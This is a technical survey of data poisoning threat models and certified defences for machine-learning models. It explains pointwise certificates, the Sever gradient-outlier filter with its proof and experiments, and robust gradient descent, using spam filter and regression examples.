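# Robust aggregation and certified defences against data poisoning and label flipping

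## Poisoned training data and two kinds of guarantee

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes a machine-learning system's training set so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The most exposed systems are those that learn from data supplied by users, such as spam filters, product recommenders and detectors of fake reviews. For example, a user who marks junk mail as legitimate slightly changes the data used to train the next version of the filter.

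Many defences try to find and remove suspicious examples before training, but they have a poor record against determined attackers. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, cite work in which a strong enough attacker gets past this kind of cleaning. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, criticise heuristic defences in general for the same reason. This weakness has led to interest in defences that come with a proof. Some proofs, such as the one for Sever, which filters outliers by their gradients, bound how bad the whole model can become. Others, such as those for smoothing over randomly flipped labels, show that a particular prediction would have been the same under any attack up to a given size.

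### How one example moves a model

Training usually means choosing parameters that make the average loss over the training set small, where the loss measures how badly the model does on one example. The designer uses this average as an estimate of the expected loss over the distribution that the data come from, which is what the designer wants to be small. The gradient of an example's loss is the direction in which that loss rises fastest as the parameters change. Each example therefore moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and moves them further if its gradient is larger. Training settles where the gradients sum to zero.

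Least squares with a single parameter w shows the problem. The model predicts w·x, the loss on an example (x, y) is ½(wx − y)², and the gradient is x(wx − y). Take three clean examples: (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Their gradients add up to 14w − 28, which is zero at w = 2, a perfect fit. If an attacker adds one example, (1, M), the sum becomes 15w − 28 − M, so the fitted slope is (28 + M)/15. To get a slope of −100, the attacker sets M = −1,528. With a million clean examples instead of three, the attacker would only need an M that is larger in magnitude.

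A label of −1,528 among labels of 2, 4 and 6 is easy to spot, but an attacker who also controls the input can make the poisoned example harder to detect. If the added example is (100, −10,000), the fitted slope is about −99.9. The model misses the poisoned example by about 14 and the clean ones by about 102, 204 and 306, so a defender who removes the worst-fitting example removes a clean one. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) found in their experiments for *Sever* that outliers that act together often have lower loss under the learned model than the real data do. In this toy case, the input of 100 would still reveal the poisoned example, but with hundreds of input dimensions, an outlier need not look extreme in any one of them.

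Classification limits the attacker somewhat, since each label has to be one of the classes, but it does not remove the problem. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied defenders who remove outliers and then train as usual. This defence held up well on two image datasets, but on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, adding 3% poisoned data could raise test error from 12% to 23%.

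### What the attacker may do

A proof requires a precise description of the attacker. In the ε-contamination model, n clean examples are drawn from the true distribution. The attacker inspects all of them and replaces any εn with arbitrary examples before the learner receives the dataset. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove their theorems in this model, which surveys such as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) call strong contamination.

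The statistician Peter Huber's older model, from 1964, assumes a weaker attacker. Each example comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution Q of the attacker's choosing with probability ε. The attacker does not see the clean sample first and, as *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) stresses, can add bad points but cannot remove good ones. The number of bad points is also random, and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that only its mean is fixed, at εN in a sample of N. The power to remove points matters because, if a filter's training data contains ten examples of a new scam, an attacker could delete all ten. Theory and experiments sometimes assume different attackers. The theorems for Sever allow the attacker to replace points, while in the experiments the attacker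 only adds them.

Work on certifying single predictions tends to measure attack size as a number of examples instead of a fraction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, define it as the number of examples inserted plus the number deleted, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) measures the distance between training sets the same way. Changing an existing example therefore counts as two, a deletion and an insertion. In label flipping, the attacker changes only labels, and the attack size is the number changed.

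| Threat model | What the attacker does | Usual unit | In insertions plus deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | Inspects n clean examples, replaces any εn | Fraction of examples | 2εn |
| Huber's model | Adds outliers without seeing the clean sample | Expected fraction of examples | About εn, all insertions |
| Insertion and deletion | Adds or removes any examples | Number of examples | 1 for each |
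| Label flipping | Changes labels only | Number of labels | 2 for each flip |

These units are easy to confuse when comparing results. A certificate for nine insertions or deletions covers only four replaced examples. For a training set of 50,000, ε = 1% means 500 replacements, or 1,000 insertions and deletions. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) also defines an attacker who adds and removes examples, but its budget b allows b removals and b additions, twice as many changes as the same number allows in Levine and Feizi's count. A certificate for 2r insertions and deletions covers r label flips, but a certificate for label flips does not cover new inputs. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) uses the total size of the changes to all the training images, which has no fixed conversion to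 a number of examples.

Accidental label errors are far less dangerous than deliberate ones. Suppose a spam filter classifies each message by the majority label of the five most similar training messages, and for one message all five are labelled "legitimate". If careless annotators get 10% of labels wrong at random, or about 1,000 in a training set of 10,000, the chance that three or more of those five are wrong is less than 1%, so the prediction almost never changes. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can change it with three. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an undefended neural network trained on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 images of dogs and fish, and could change the prediction on over 99% of test images with at most 23 flips for each image. They describe their attacks as rudimentary, so the minimum number of flips needed is probably lower.

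Attackers also differ in their aims. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower overall performance, from targeted attacks, which cause errors on specific inputs, and from backdoor attacks. A backdoor attack corrupts the training set so that the model misbehaves only when an input contains a particular trigger pattern. A clean-label attack uses training examples whose labels look correct.

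### Bounding the average, or certifying one prediction

An average-loss guarantee is a bound on the learned model's expected loss over the clean data distribution. For convex losses, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that with probability at least 9/10 their method finds parameters whose expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most

O((σ√ε + γ)R).

Here σ limits how widely the clean examples' gradients spread in any direction, γ measures how far the underlying learner stops from an exact optimum, and R is the radius of the region of allowed parameters. The assumption about clean data enters through σ. If the clean gradients vary wildly, σ is large and the bound is of little use. Steinhardt and colleagues make similar assumptions for their bounds, namely that the dataset is large enough for training error to track test error and that outliers among the clean data have little effect on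 the model.

Suppose a learning algorithm L, trained on S, makes the prediction L(S, x) on a test input x. A pointwise certificate for x proves that L(S′, x) = L(S, x) for every training set S′ within attack size r of S. The largest r for which it proves this is the certified radius for x. (Mohgaonkar and colleagues use that term for the largest r for which the equality actually holds, which most certificates underestimate.) In the five-neighbour spam filter, a unanimous vote has a certified radius of two label flips.

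Checking every S′ by retraining is infeasible. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) reports a proof, found in 90 seconds, that an image of a handwritten seven keeps its classification for up to 192 poisoned training elements; brute force would have required training on about 10^432 datasets. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that even for linear classifiers under label flipping, finding the exact number of flips a prediction survives is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Most certificates therefore give only a lower bound on how much poisoning a prediction survives. Zero is always a valid bound, as *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) notes, so a useful certificate must prove a larger one.

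Researchers summarise many certificates with certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. It equals ordinary accuracy at r = 0 and never rises as r grows. Levine and Feizi also report the attack size at which it falls to 50%, which they call median certified robustness. Certified accuracy allows the attacker to choose a different attack of size up to r for each test input, so certified accuracy of 80% at 20 flips is a stronger claim than 80% accuracy after any one attack of 20 flips.

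A certified radius requires no assumption about the data distribution, because it is a fact about one algorithm, one training set and one input. Measuring certified accuracy on a test set requires no such assumption either, but using it to predict performance on future inputs assumes that those inputs resemble the test set.

Which guarantee to prefer depends mostly on how much harm a single bad prediction does. A provider that filters a million messages a day cares about the total number of mistakes. If an attack can raise the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, it causes at most a thousand extra mistakes a day, which is annoying but tolerable. An average-loss guarantee also limits how far the model is from a good one, which a certificate of unchanged predictions cannot do. Its weakness is that all thousand mistakes might be on the attacker's own messages.

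Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that in loan or parole decisions, it is often unacceptable to classify some fraction of the population correctly and leave the rest open to error without knowing who they are. A pointwise certificate applies to an individual applicant's decision. If the certified radius is 50 labels and the bank is confident that nobody could have altered more than 50, it can be equally confident that altered labels did not change that applicant's decision.

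A model can perform well on average under attack even if the attacker can change any one prediction they choose, and results on the Dogfish dataset suggest how large this gap can be. Dogfish was one of the two image datasets that Steinhardt and colleagues found resilient to attacks meant to raise overall loss, yet in another study 23 flipped labels were enough to change almost any single prediction. The comparison is rough because the attackers in the first study added examples instead of flipping labels, and the network in the second had no defence.

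### What a certificate proves

Defenders rarely have the clean training set, and the data they do have may already have been poisoned. A certificate computed from poisoned data can still be useful. The unanimous vote described earlier has a certified radius of two flips. If an attacker had already flipped two labels before training, the clean set would be two flips away from the observed set. That is within the radius, so training on the clean set would have produced the same prediction.

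The argument requires that the certificate be valid for any starting training set, and that undoing an attack be an attack of the same kind and size. Gao and colleagues call an algorithm that meets the first requirement a universal certifying learner. Levine and Feizi's theorem meets it because the theorem relates any two training sets that are close enough. The second requirement holds for label flips, and for insertions and deletions counted together. It would fail for a certificate that covered only insertions, because recovering the clean set would require deletions.

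The attacker can still shrink the certified radius. If the clean vote is 5–0, two flips leave it at 3–2. The prediction is unchanged, but the defender now computes a certified radius of zero and cannot tell that the attack failed to change it. For the observed radius to be sure of covering an attack of size k, the clean radius has to be about 2k. Certified accuracies measured on clean benchmark data therefore suggest larger radii than a defender would see after an attack.

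A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, though it is also commonly misread as evidence that the prediction is right. A classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "not spam" has an infinite certified radius on every input. Rosenfeld and colleagues plot such a constant classifier as a reference line, with 50% certified accuracy at any attack size on a balanced two-class problem. In a later article, *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), Rosenfeld writes of a certified prediction that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". For the bank, a certificate can rule out tampering up to a stated size as the cause of a decision, but the decision may still be a bad one for the applicant.

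A learner can certify that a prediction is correct under a strong assumption. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) assume that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules and, in their main setting, that it labels the clean data without error. If the attacker corrupted at most a fraction η of the examples, the true rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the observed examples. It is therefore among the rules in the class whose observed error is at most η. If all of those rules give an input x the same label, that label is correct; otherwise, the learner abstains.

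The class has to be fairly rigid for this guarantee to be useful. Blum and Saless (2024) point out in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that if two rules in the class both fit the training set perfectly but disagree on x, the learner must abstain on x even without an attack. A learner using a neural network large enough to fit almost any labelling would probably have to abstain on most new inputs. They therefore weaken the definition so that it can still give a useful answer for flexible classes.

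## Sever: filtering outliers by their gradients

Sever is a wrapper that makes an ordinary learning algorithm harder to poison. Diakonikolas and colleagues released it in 2018 and revised it in 2019. It trains a model on all the data, computes the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters, removes some of the examples whose gradients look suspicious, and trains again. It works with least squares, a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained to leave a margin between two classes), or any other learner that brings the average gradient close to zero. If the clean data are well enough behaved, the final model has an average-loss guarantee that does not weaken as the number of parameters grows.

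Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which gradients are suspicious, because the obvious tests fail when there are many parameters.

### Why checks on length or loss fail

One such test removes examples whose gradients are unusually long. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and the coordinates of each clean gradient are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The squared length of a clean gradient is then a sum of 10,000 terms that average 1, so almost every clean gradient has a length close to 100. An attacker who controls 1% of the examples can give each of them a gradient of length 100, and a length test cannot separate them from the rest. If these gradients all point in the same direction, they shift the average gradient by 1% of 100, which is 1.0. With 100,000 clean examples, the sampling error in the average gradient would be only about 0.3.

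Checking one parameter at a time does not help, because the attacker can choose a direction that involves all 10,000 parameters equally. A displacement of 100 in that direction shifts each parameter by only 1, which is one standard deviation.

The damage also grows with the number of parameters, d. Clean gradients are about √d long, so the attacker can hide outliers at that distance and shift the average by about ε√d. For a model with a million parameters, outliers making up 1% of the data could shift it by 10. Replacing the mean with a median does not fix this. As *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* explains, the median of each coordinate and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) can both have errors of order ε√d.

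Tests based on loss fail for a different reason. In the earlier regression example, the poisoned point (100, −10,000) had a smaller loss than any of the three clean points because the fitted line had moved towards it. Its gradient still identifies it. At the fitted slope of about −99.9, the poisoned point has a gradient of about 1,426, and the clean points have gradients of about −102, −407 and −917. The gradients must add up to zero at the fitted slope, so the poisoned one is as large in magnitude as the three clean ones combined.

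The same balance holds for any model that has finished training. If a few outliers keep the model far from where the clean data alone would put it, the clean gradients do not average to zero there, and the outliers' gradients have to cancel them. A few outliers can do that only if their gradients are large on average and point in roughly the same direction.

Such a group of outliers increases the variance along their shared direction. In the example with 10,000 parameters, the outliers at distance 100 add 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99, to the variance in that direction, compared with about 1 from the clean data. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* gives the general rule. To shift the average by δ, a fraction ε of outliers must lie at an average distance of at least δ/ε along the direction of the shift, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. If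 the defender can keep the added variance near 1, the shift is at most about √ε, which is 0.1 in this example instead of 1.0. For clean gradients with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ√ε, regardless of the number of parameters.

Outliers that point in random directions would also pass this test, but they do little harm because they mostly cancel out. Among 100,000 examples, 1,000 outliers at distance 100 in random directions would shift the average by only about 0.03. The defence therefore only has to break up groups of outliers that push the average in the same direction.

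### The algorithm step by step

Sever starts with all n training examples and a number σ, which is the defender's bound on how widely clean gradients spread in any direction. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Train the model on the remaining examples to get parameters w.
2. Compute the gradient of each remaining example's loss at w, and subtract the average gradient from each one.
3. Put these centred gradients into a matrix with one row for each example and one column for each parameter. Find the matrix's top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred gradients vary most.
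4. Give each example a score τ, the square of its centred gradient's projection onto v.
5. If the mean score is below a threshold, stop and return w.
6. Otherwise, draw a number T uniformly at random between zero and the largest score, remove every example that scores T or more, and return to step 1.

Steps 3 to 6 are a spectral filter that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) refined for robust mean estimation in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. Sever applies it to gradients. The idea of removing outliers by projecting onto the direction of greatest variance is older. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* traces it to work on learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted data.

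The mean score in step 5 equals the variance of the gradients along v, so the step tests whether any direction has more variance than clean data should produce. The short pseudocode that Diakonikolas and colleagues give for this step compares the sum of the scores with a constant times σ. But the sum grows with the number of examples, and the scores are squared quantities, so they should be compared with σ². A filter that followed this pseudocode literally would remove points from almost any large clean dataset. The proof in their appendix uses the mean score and writes the threshold as 12σ, although its arithmetic requires 12σ².

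Step 6 removes each example with a probability equal to its score divided by the largest score. It always removes the example with the largest score, so the procedure ends after at most n rounds. In the 2017 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues explain why the cut-off is random. If clean data have thin tails, as Gaussian data do, the defender can look for a distance beyond which there are more points than clean data would plausibly produce, and remove every point beyond it. If the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, there may be no such distance, but a random cut-off still removes more bad points than good ones on average.

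In the four-point regression, the scores are about 2,033,000 for the poisoned point and 840,000, 166,000 and 10,000 for the clean ones. The poisoned point always goes. With a probability of about 59%, it is the only one to go, and the next fit has a slope of exactly 2. In nearly all other cases the filter also removes one or two clean points, but any clean point that remains is enough to give a slope of 2. (This example has only one parameter, so there is only one direction to consider.)

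The example with 10,000 parameters is closer to a real attack. Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, of which 1,000 are outliers at distance 100. The outliers have moved the average gradient by 1, so they lie 99 from it and score about 9,800 each. Clean examples score about 2 on average, and the mean score over all examples is about 100, far above the threshold of 12. Because the outliers share the highest score, the filter removes all of them. It also removes about 20 clean examples on average, but more than 99% of draws of T remove none, while an extremely low draw removes a large number.

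If an attacker expects the filter, they will move the outliers closer. At distance 10, the outliers add only about 1 to the variance and shift the average by 0.1. A threshold of 12 would even allow outliers at distance 33, which would bring the total variance to just under 12 and shift the average by about 0.33. The theorem's O notation omits constants of this kind.

Sever filters only after training finishes, so it can use any existing training software. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that it often needs only a small, constant number of retrainings. They also describe a slower version that filters at every step of gradient descent and requires weaker assumptions about the data.

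### What the theorem guarantees

Let f̄(w) be the expected loss over the clean distribution at parameters w. The main theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues assumes that the training set contains at least (1 − ε)n good examples that satisfy two conditions at every allowed value of w:

- The covariance matrix of the good examples' gradients is at most σ²I. In other words, their variance is at most σ² in every direction.
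- The average gradient of the good examples differs from the gradient of f̄ by at most σ√ε.

The losses must also be bounded below on a closed region of allowed parameters. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of f̄. At that point, moving in any direction that stays inside the allowed region reduces f̄ at a rate of at most γ + O(σ√ε). Here γ measures how far the underlying learner stops from an exact optimum on the data it receives.

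The conditions have to hold at every w, not just near the best parameters, because the attacker influences where training ends up.

The theorem does not require convex losses, so it formally applies to neural networks. But for a non-convex loss, a critical point can be a poor local minimum or a saddle point, and the theorem then guarantees little about how well the model performs.

Convex losses allow a stronger conclusion, provided that ε is below some fixed constant. The expected loss then exceeds the best possible by at most O((σ√ε + γ)R), the bound given earlier for an allowed region of radius R. The bound improves if f̄ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount ξ > 0 in every direction. If w* is the best set of parameters in the region, then

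f̄(w) − f̄(w*) = O((σ²ε + γ²)/ξ).

The bound improves because, with curvature of at least ξ, the gradient can be small only near the optimum. If the gradient has size g, the distance to w* is at most 2g/ξ and the excess loss is at most 2g²/ξ. Because the excess loss bound uses the square of the gradient, √ε becomes ε. If σ = 1, ξ = 1, R = 10, γ = 0 and ε = 1%, the convex bound is a constant times 1, and the strongly convex bound is a constant times 0.01.

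In practice, σ is hard to set because the defender has no clean dataset to measure it from. If σ is too low, the filter keeps removing clean examples, and if it is too high, the guarantee is weaker than necessary.

### Why the filter makes progress

After each round of training, the filter either removes some examples or stops. The proof shows that either outcome is good for the defender.

Suppose first that the filter removes examples, so the mean score exceeds 12σ². Since the filter removes each example with probability proportional to its score, Diakonikolas and colleagues only need to show that the outliers account for at least half of the total score. Their argument has two cases, depending on how far the outliers have pulled the overall average away from the good examples' average along v.

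If the two averages are within 2σ of each other, a good example scores at most 6σ² on average. Up to 4σ² comes from the distance between the averages, and up to 2σ² from the good examples' own variance, which is bounded by 2σ² instead of σ² because some good examples may already be missing. Since 6σ² is less than half of the mean score, the outliers must account for more than half of the total score.

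If the averages are more than 2σ apart, the outliers must be much further from the overall average, on the other side, to balance the more numerous good examples. If outliers make up 1% of the data, their average must be 99 times as far from the overall average as the good examples' average is. Squaring these distances gives the outliers very large scores, which more than make up for their small number.

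Either way, a round removes at least as many outliers as good examples in expectation. The number of outliers still present plus the number of good examples removed therefore never rises in expectation. This sum starts at no more than εn. Because it is also never negative, the probability that it ever exceeds ten times its starting value is at most 1/10, which gives the theorem's success probability of 9/10.

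The proof also requires at least two thirds of the examples to remain. In the worst case it covers, Sever removes 11εn examples, so the argument as written works for ε up to about 3%. The proof also allows a fairly large loss of clean data. With ε = 1%, a successful run could remove all of the outliers (1% of the examples) and good examples amounting to another 10%.

When the filter stops, the variance of the remaining gradients is O(σ²) in every direction, and at most 10εn outliers remain. A small fraction of points cannot move an average far without adding a lot of variance, so these outliers shift the average gradient by at most O(σ√ε). The loss of good examples, whether the filter or the attacker removed them, also shifts it by at most O(σ√ε), because the variance of their gradients is bounded. The learner has already brought the average gradient of the remaining data to within γ of zero,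 so the gradient of f̄ is within γ + O(σ√ε) of zero, which is the theorem's bound.

The attacker's deletions matter here because no filter can detect an example that is no longer in the dataset. The covariance condition limits the damage because, if clean gradients have bounded variance, deleting a small group of clean examples cannot move the average by much more than σ√ε.

The failure probability of 1/10, which seems high for a security guarantee, comes partly from using one random threshold for all the examples. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* describes a filter for mean estimation that reduces the failure probability to exp(−Ω(εn)) by deciding independently whether to remove each point. But it suggests that a shared threshold may work better in practice, because its occasional bad runs must be offset by runs that are better than the theory guarantees.

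*Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via $\ell_0$ Minimization* (2020) notes that iterative filters of this type are effective at identifying a single cluster of outliers, but gives an example with a different arrangement in which they may remove many good points. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees only that the number of good points lost is at most a multiple of the number of outliers.

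### How much clean data the guarantee requires

The two conditions concern the particular examples in the training set, so a further argument must show that a large enough sample will satisfy them. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for smooth losses with bounded gradients, on the order of d/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the loss. They also work out three standard models in detail.

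| Model | Main assumptions about clean data | Examples needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares regression | Linear relationship with independent noise; inputs have bounded fourth moments and vary in every direction | O(d⁵/ε²) | Parameters within O(√ε) of the true ones |
| Support vector machine (hinge loss) | Inputs have bounded second moments; few lie near any one hyperplane | O(d log(d/ε)/ε) | Expected loss within O(ε^¼) of the best |
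| Logistic regression | As for hinge loss, with a slightly different margin | O(d log(d/ε)/ε) | Expected loss within O(ε^¼ √log(1/ε)) of the best |

Regression needs an assumption about fourth moments because the gradient of the squared loss is the input multiplied by the residual, which also depends on the input. The variance of the gradient therefore involves fourth powers of the inputs. It also grows with the square of the distance between w and the true parameters, so no single σ is right for the whole region. Diakonikolas and colleagues address this by running Sever several times, each time searching a smaller ball around the previous answer. The number of runs grows only logarithmically with the size of the original region.

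The d⁵ term makes the sample requirement very large. The drug discovery dataset in the Sever experiments has 410 input dimensions, so with ε = 10% the formula gives about 10¹⁵ examples before constants, whereas the training set has 3,084. In their conference slides on Sever, Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the general sample complexity as polynomial "but not super tight". The requirement probably comes more from the proof method than from the difficulty of the problem. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* mentions a regression algorithm with nearly optimal sample complexity for Gaussian inputs, and *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) applies the spectral filter to the inputs instead of the gradients.

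The classification results have more reasonable sample sizes but weaker error bounds. The exponent of ¼ in these bounds comes from a trade-off in choosing R, the size of the region allowed for the parameters. Sever's bound for convex losses grows as R√ε, so a smaller R gives a better bound. But the best classifier may have large parameters, and scaling them down to fit inside the region increases the loss on inputs near the decision boundary. By assumption, only about 1/R of the inputs are close enough to be affected. Balancing the two errors by setting R√ε equal to 1/R gives R = ε^(−¼) and a total error of order ε^¼.

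With 1% of outliers, ε^¼ is about 0.32. A classifier with all its parameters set to zero has a hinge loss of 1, so even without constant factors, the attacker might add about a third of the loss of a useless model. Reducing ε^¼ to 0.1 would require the attacker's share to be 0.01%, or one example in 10,000. The theorem shows how the error scales with ε and d, but it does not guarantee that a spam filter with 1% of its data poisoned will work well, which has to be tested by experiment.

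### The experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a different version of Sever from the one they analysed. The tested version removes the top-scoring fraction p of examples in each round and stops after a fixed number of rounds, r. It has no random threshold, no σ and no test of whether the variance is low enough, so the theorem does not apply to it. The experiments also set p using the true value of ε, the amount of poison, which a real defender would have to guess.

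The attackers in the experiments could only add examples, and the number they added ranged from 0.5% to 10% of the size of the clean dataset. All the defences also benefited from a regularisation setting (the strength of a penalty on large parameters) chosen using uncorrupted data.

Diakonikolas and colleagues compared Sever with six baselines. One removed no points. Four removed the same number of points as Sever but ranked them by a different measure: the input's distance from the mean, the loss, the gradient's length, or the gradient's distance from the average gradient. The sixth, RANSAC, fitted the model to many random subsets and kept the best fit. The baseline that uses distance from the average gradient is the most informative comparison, because it differs from Sever only in using the full length of the centred gradient instead of its projection onto v.

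#### Regression

For regression, the base learner was ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters. One dataset was synthetic, with 5,000 training points, each with 500 Gaussian inputs. The other was the drug discovery dataset, where the task is to predict protein activity levels.

The attack was designed to make the model predict zero for every input. A least-squares fit depends on the correlation between inputs and responses, so the attacker computed that correlation on the clean data and added a cluster of points that cancelled it. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned two parameters that controlled the cluster's position, so that the attack would evade the baselines while damaging the model. They also added a little random noise to each outlier's inputs, which made the attack more harmful. Each defence ran for four rounds and removed a fraction ε/2 of the points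 in each round.

Sever did substantially better than the baselines once outliers exceeded about 1.5% of the synthetic data and 5.5% of the drug data. Most of the baselines did worse than no defence. Their scores for the outliers fell well inside the range of the clean scores, so they mainly removed clean points, which gave the outliers more influence over the fit. Sever's scores put the outliers clearly in the tail.

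With 10% of outliers on the drug data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 for a model trained on uncorrupted data. Sever's lead over the best baseline was modest, since the attack raised its error by 0.19 and the baseline's by 0.28. When the attack was tuned against Sever instead, Sever's error remained fairly small. At low rates of poisoning, every method did better than the model trained on uncorrupted data, apparently because they all removed a few natural outliers that were already in the dataset.

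#### Classification and spam

The classification experiments used a support vector machine as the base learner. On synthetic data with 500 inputs, the model's test error was 5.8% without poisoning. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated 56 attacks at each poisoning rate from 0.5% to 3%. The most effective attack on the loss baseline pushed its error above 30% with 1.5% outliers, whereas Sever's error never exceeded 9.05% under any attack.

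The spam data came from Enron emails, with 4,137 for training and 1,035 for testing. Each email had 5,116 features, more than the number of training emails. The theorem for hinge loss would require far more data, several million examples at this dimension and ε = 1%, ignoring constant factors. The outliers came from an algorithm, run with 96 different settings, that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang developed in 2018 to evade common methods of outlier removal.

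Sever handled each class separately here, as does the code that Diakonikolas and colleagues released. It computed an average gradient for each class and removed a share of the points from each class. The classes in the Enron data are very unequal in size, and an attacker could put all the outliers in the smaller one, so the experiments raised the removal rate to make the filter remove at least as many points from that class as there were outliers.

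With 1% outliers (about 41 messages), Sever's highest error across the attacks was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the baselines and 3% without poisoning. On the 1,035 test messages, that is about 76 mistakes for Sever, between 139 and 212 for the baselines, and 31 for the unpoisoned model. Sever prevented most of the extra mistakes, but the attack still more than doubled the total.

With 3% outliers, Sever's highest error rose to 13.53%. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the error was never above 7% on 42 of 48 attacks, and that the other six caused the poor result. In those six, some of the outliers were hidden at first. An example that a support vector machine classifies correctly, with enough margin, has zero loss and a zero gradient, so neither looks unusual. After Sever removed the visible outliers and retrained, the new model misclassified some of the hidden ones, and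 their scores became large. Two rounds were not enough to remove them all. With a third round and a lower removal rate in each round, the error on all six fell to 7.4% or less.

The version in the theorem would have continued automatically, because it checks the variance after every retraining and stops only when no direction has unusually high variance. The tested version needed a person to notice that two rounds were too few. This is easy with a clean test set and a known attack, but a defender with only poisoned data would have had neither.

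The results probably also understate the damage a determined attacker could do. Although Diakonikolas and colleagues reported the attack settings that were worst for Sever, the spam attacks came from an algorithm built to defeat other defences. An attacker who designed outliers to keep their variance low along every direction, or to stay hidden for more rounds than the defender runs, might cause more errors than any attack tested.

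## Robust aggregation of gradients at every step

Sever checks for outliers only after a learner has finished training. A defender can instead try to limit their influence during training. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, repeatedly moves the parameters a short distance against the average gradient of the training examples. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, replace this average with a robust estimate at every step. The average estimates the gradient of the expected loss over clean data. Since that gradient is the mean of a distribution of vectors, any method for robust mean estimation can be used to estimate it.

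For contaminated data, Prasad and colleagues use a mean estimator that Lai, Rao and Vempala published in 2016. It first discards gradients that lie very far from the rest. It then ranks the directions in parameter space by how much the remaining gradients vary along them, and splits the directions into a low-variance half and a high-variance half. The estimator takes the ordinary average in the low-variance half, because outliers cannot have moved the mean by much there. It repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until only one direction is left.

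### Why the errors do not build up

Each estimated gradient is slightly wrong, and a training run uses many of them. Suppose that when the parameters are at distance D from the best ones, the estimate is off by at most aD + b. Prasad and colleagues assume that the expected loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least ξ in every direction, so the true gradient at that distance has length at least ξD. If a is smaller than ξ, the true gradient outweighs the error while D is large, and the parameters keep getting closer. They can stall only where the error is as large as the gradient, at a distance of at most

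D = b/(ξ − a).

Prasad and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance falls geometrically towards a limit of this kind, so the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance. The formula for the limit comes from working through the constants in their proof. With ξ = 1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, it gives 0.125.

The error needs a term proportional to D because clean gradients spread more widely further from the true parameters, which is also why Diakonikolas and colleagues had to run Sever several times for linear regression. Robust gradient descent handles this in a single run, but only if a stays below ξ, which limits how much contamination it can tolerate. For d parameters, the limit on ε is a constant divided by log d and by the square of the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. If the inputs have ten times as much variance in one direction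 as in another, the tolerable fraction of outliers is a hundred times smaller than for evenly spread inputs.

Within that limit, and with unlimited data, the final parameters are within O(√(ε log d)) of the true ones. This bound is larger than Sever's regression bound by a factor of √(log d), which is about 3 for 10,000 parameters. The extra factor comes from the mean estimator, and Prasad and colleagues note that a better estimator would directly improve the result.

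### Cost and assumptions compared with Sever

Both approaches need gradients on clean data that do not spread too widely in any direction. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that if two distributions differ by only a small fraction of their mass, and the gradients of both have bounded covariance at every parameter value, then parameters that minimise the expected loss on one have a bounded excess loss on the other. A defender can therefore learn from a dataset that is merely close to the clean one.

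Prasad and colleagues work in Huber's model, so their theorem covers a weaker attacker than Sever's does. They also require strong convexity, whereas Sever still has guarantees without it, though weaker ones. Their regression result assumes that the inputs have bounded eighth moments, while Sever's assumes only bounded fourth moments.

In return, they need far less data for regression. They need roughly d²/ε examples per step, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reduce their sampling error to the level of the error from outliers. For the drug discovery data with ε = 10%, that is about 1.7 million examples per step, which is far below the total that Sever's formula gives but still far more than the dataset contains. The proof also uses a fresh batch of data at every step, though Prasad and colleagues think a more complicated proof could probably avoid this.

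Sever needs much less computation than robust gradient descent when training takes many steps, because it analyses the gradients only once per round of training. Robust gradient descent analyses them at every step, so existing training software must be changed to use it. The estimator described above also builds a full covariance matrix, which has 100 million entries for a model with 10,000 parameters and a trillion for a model with a million.

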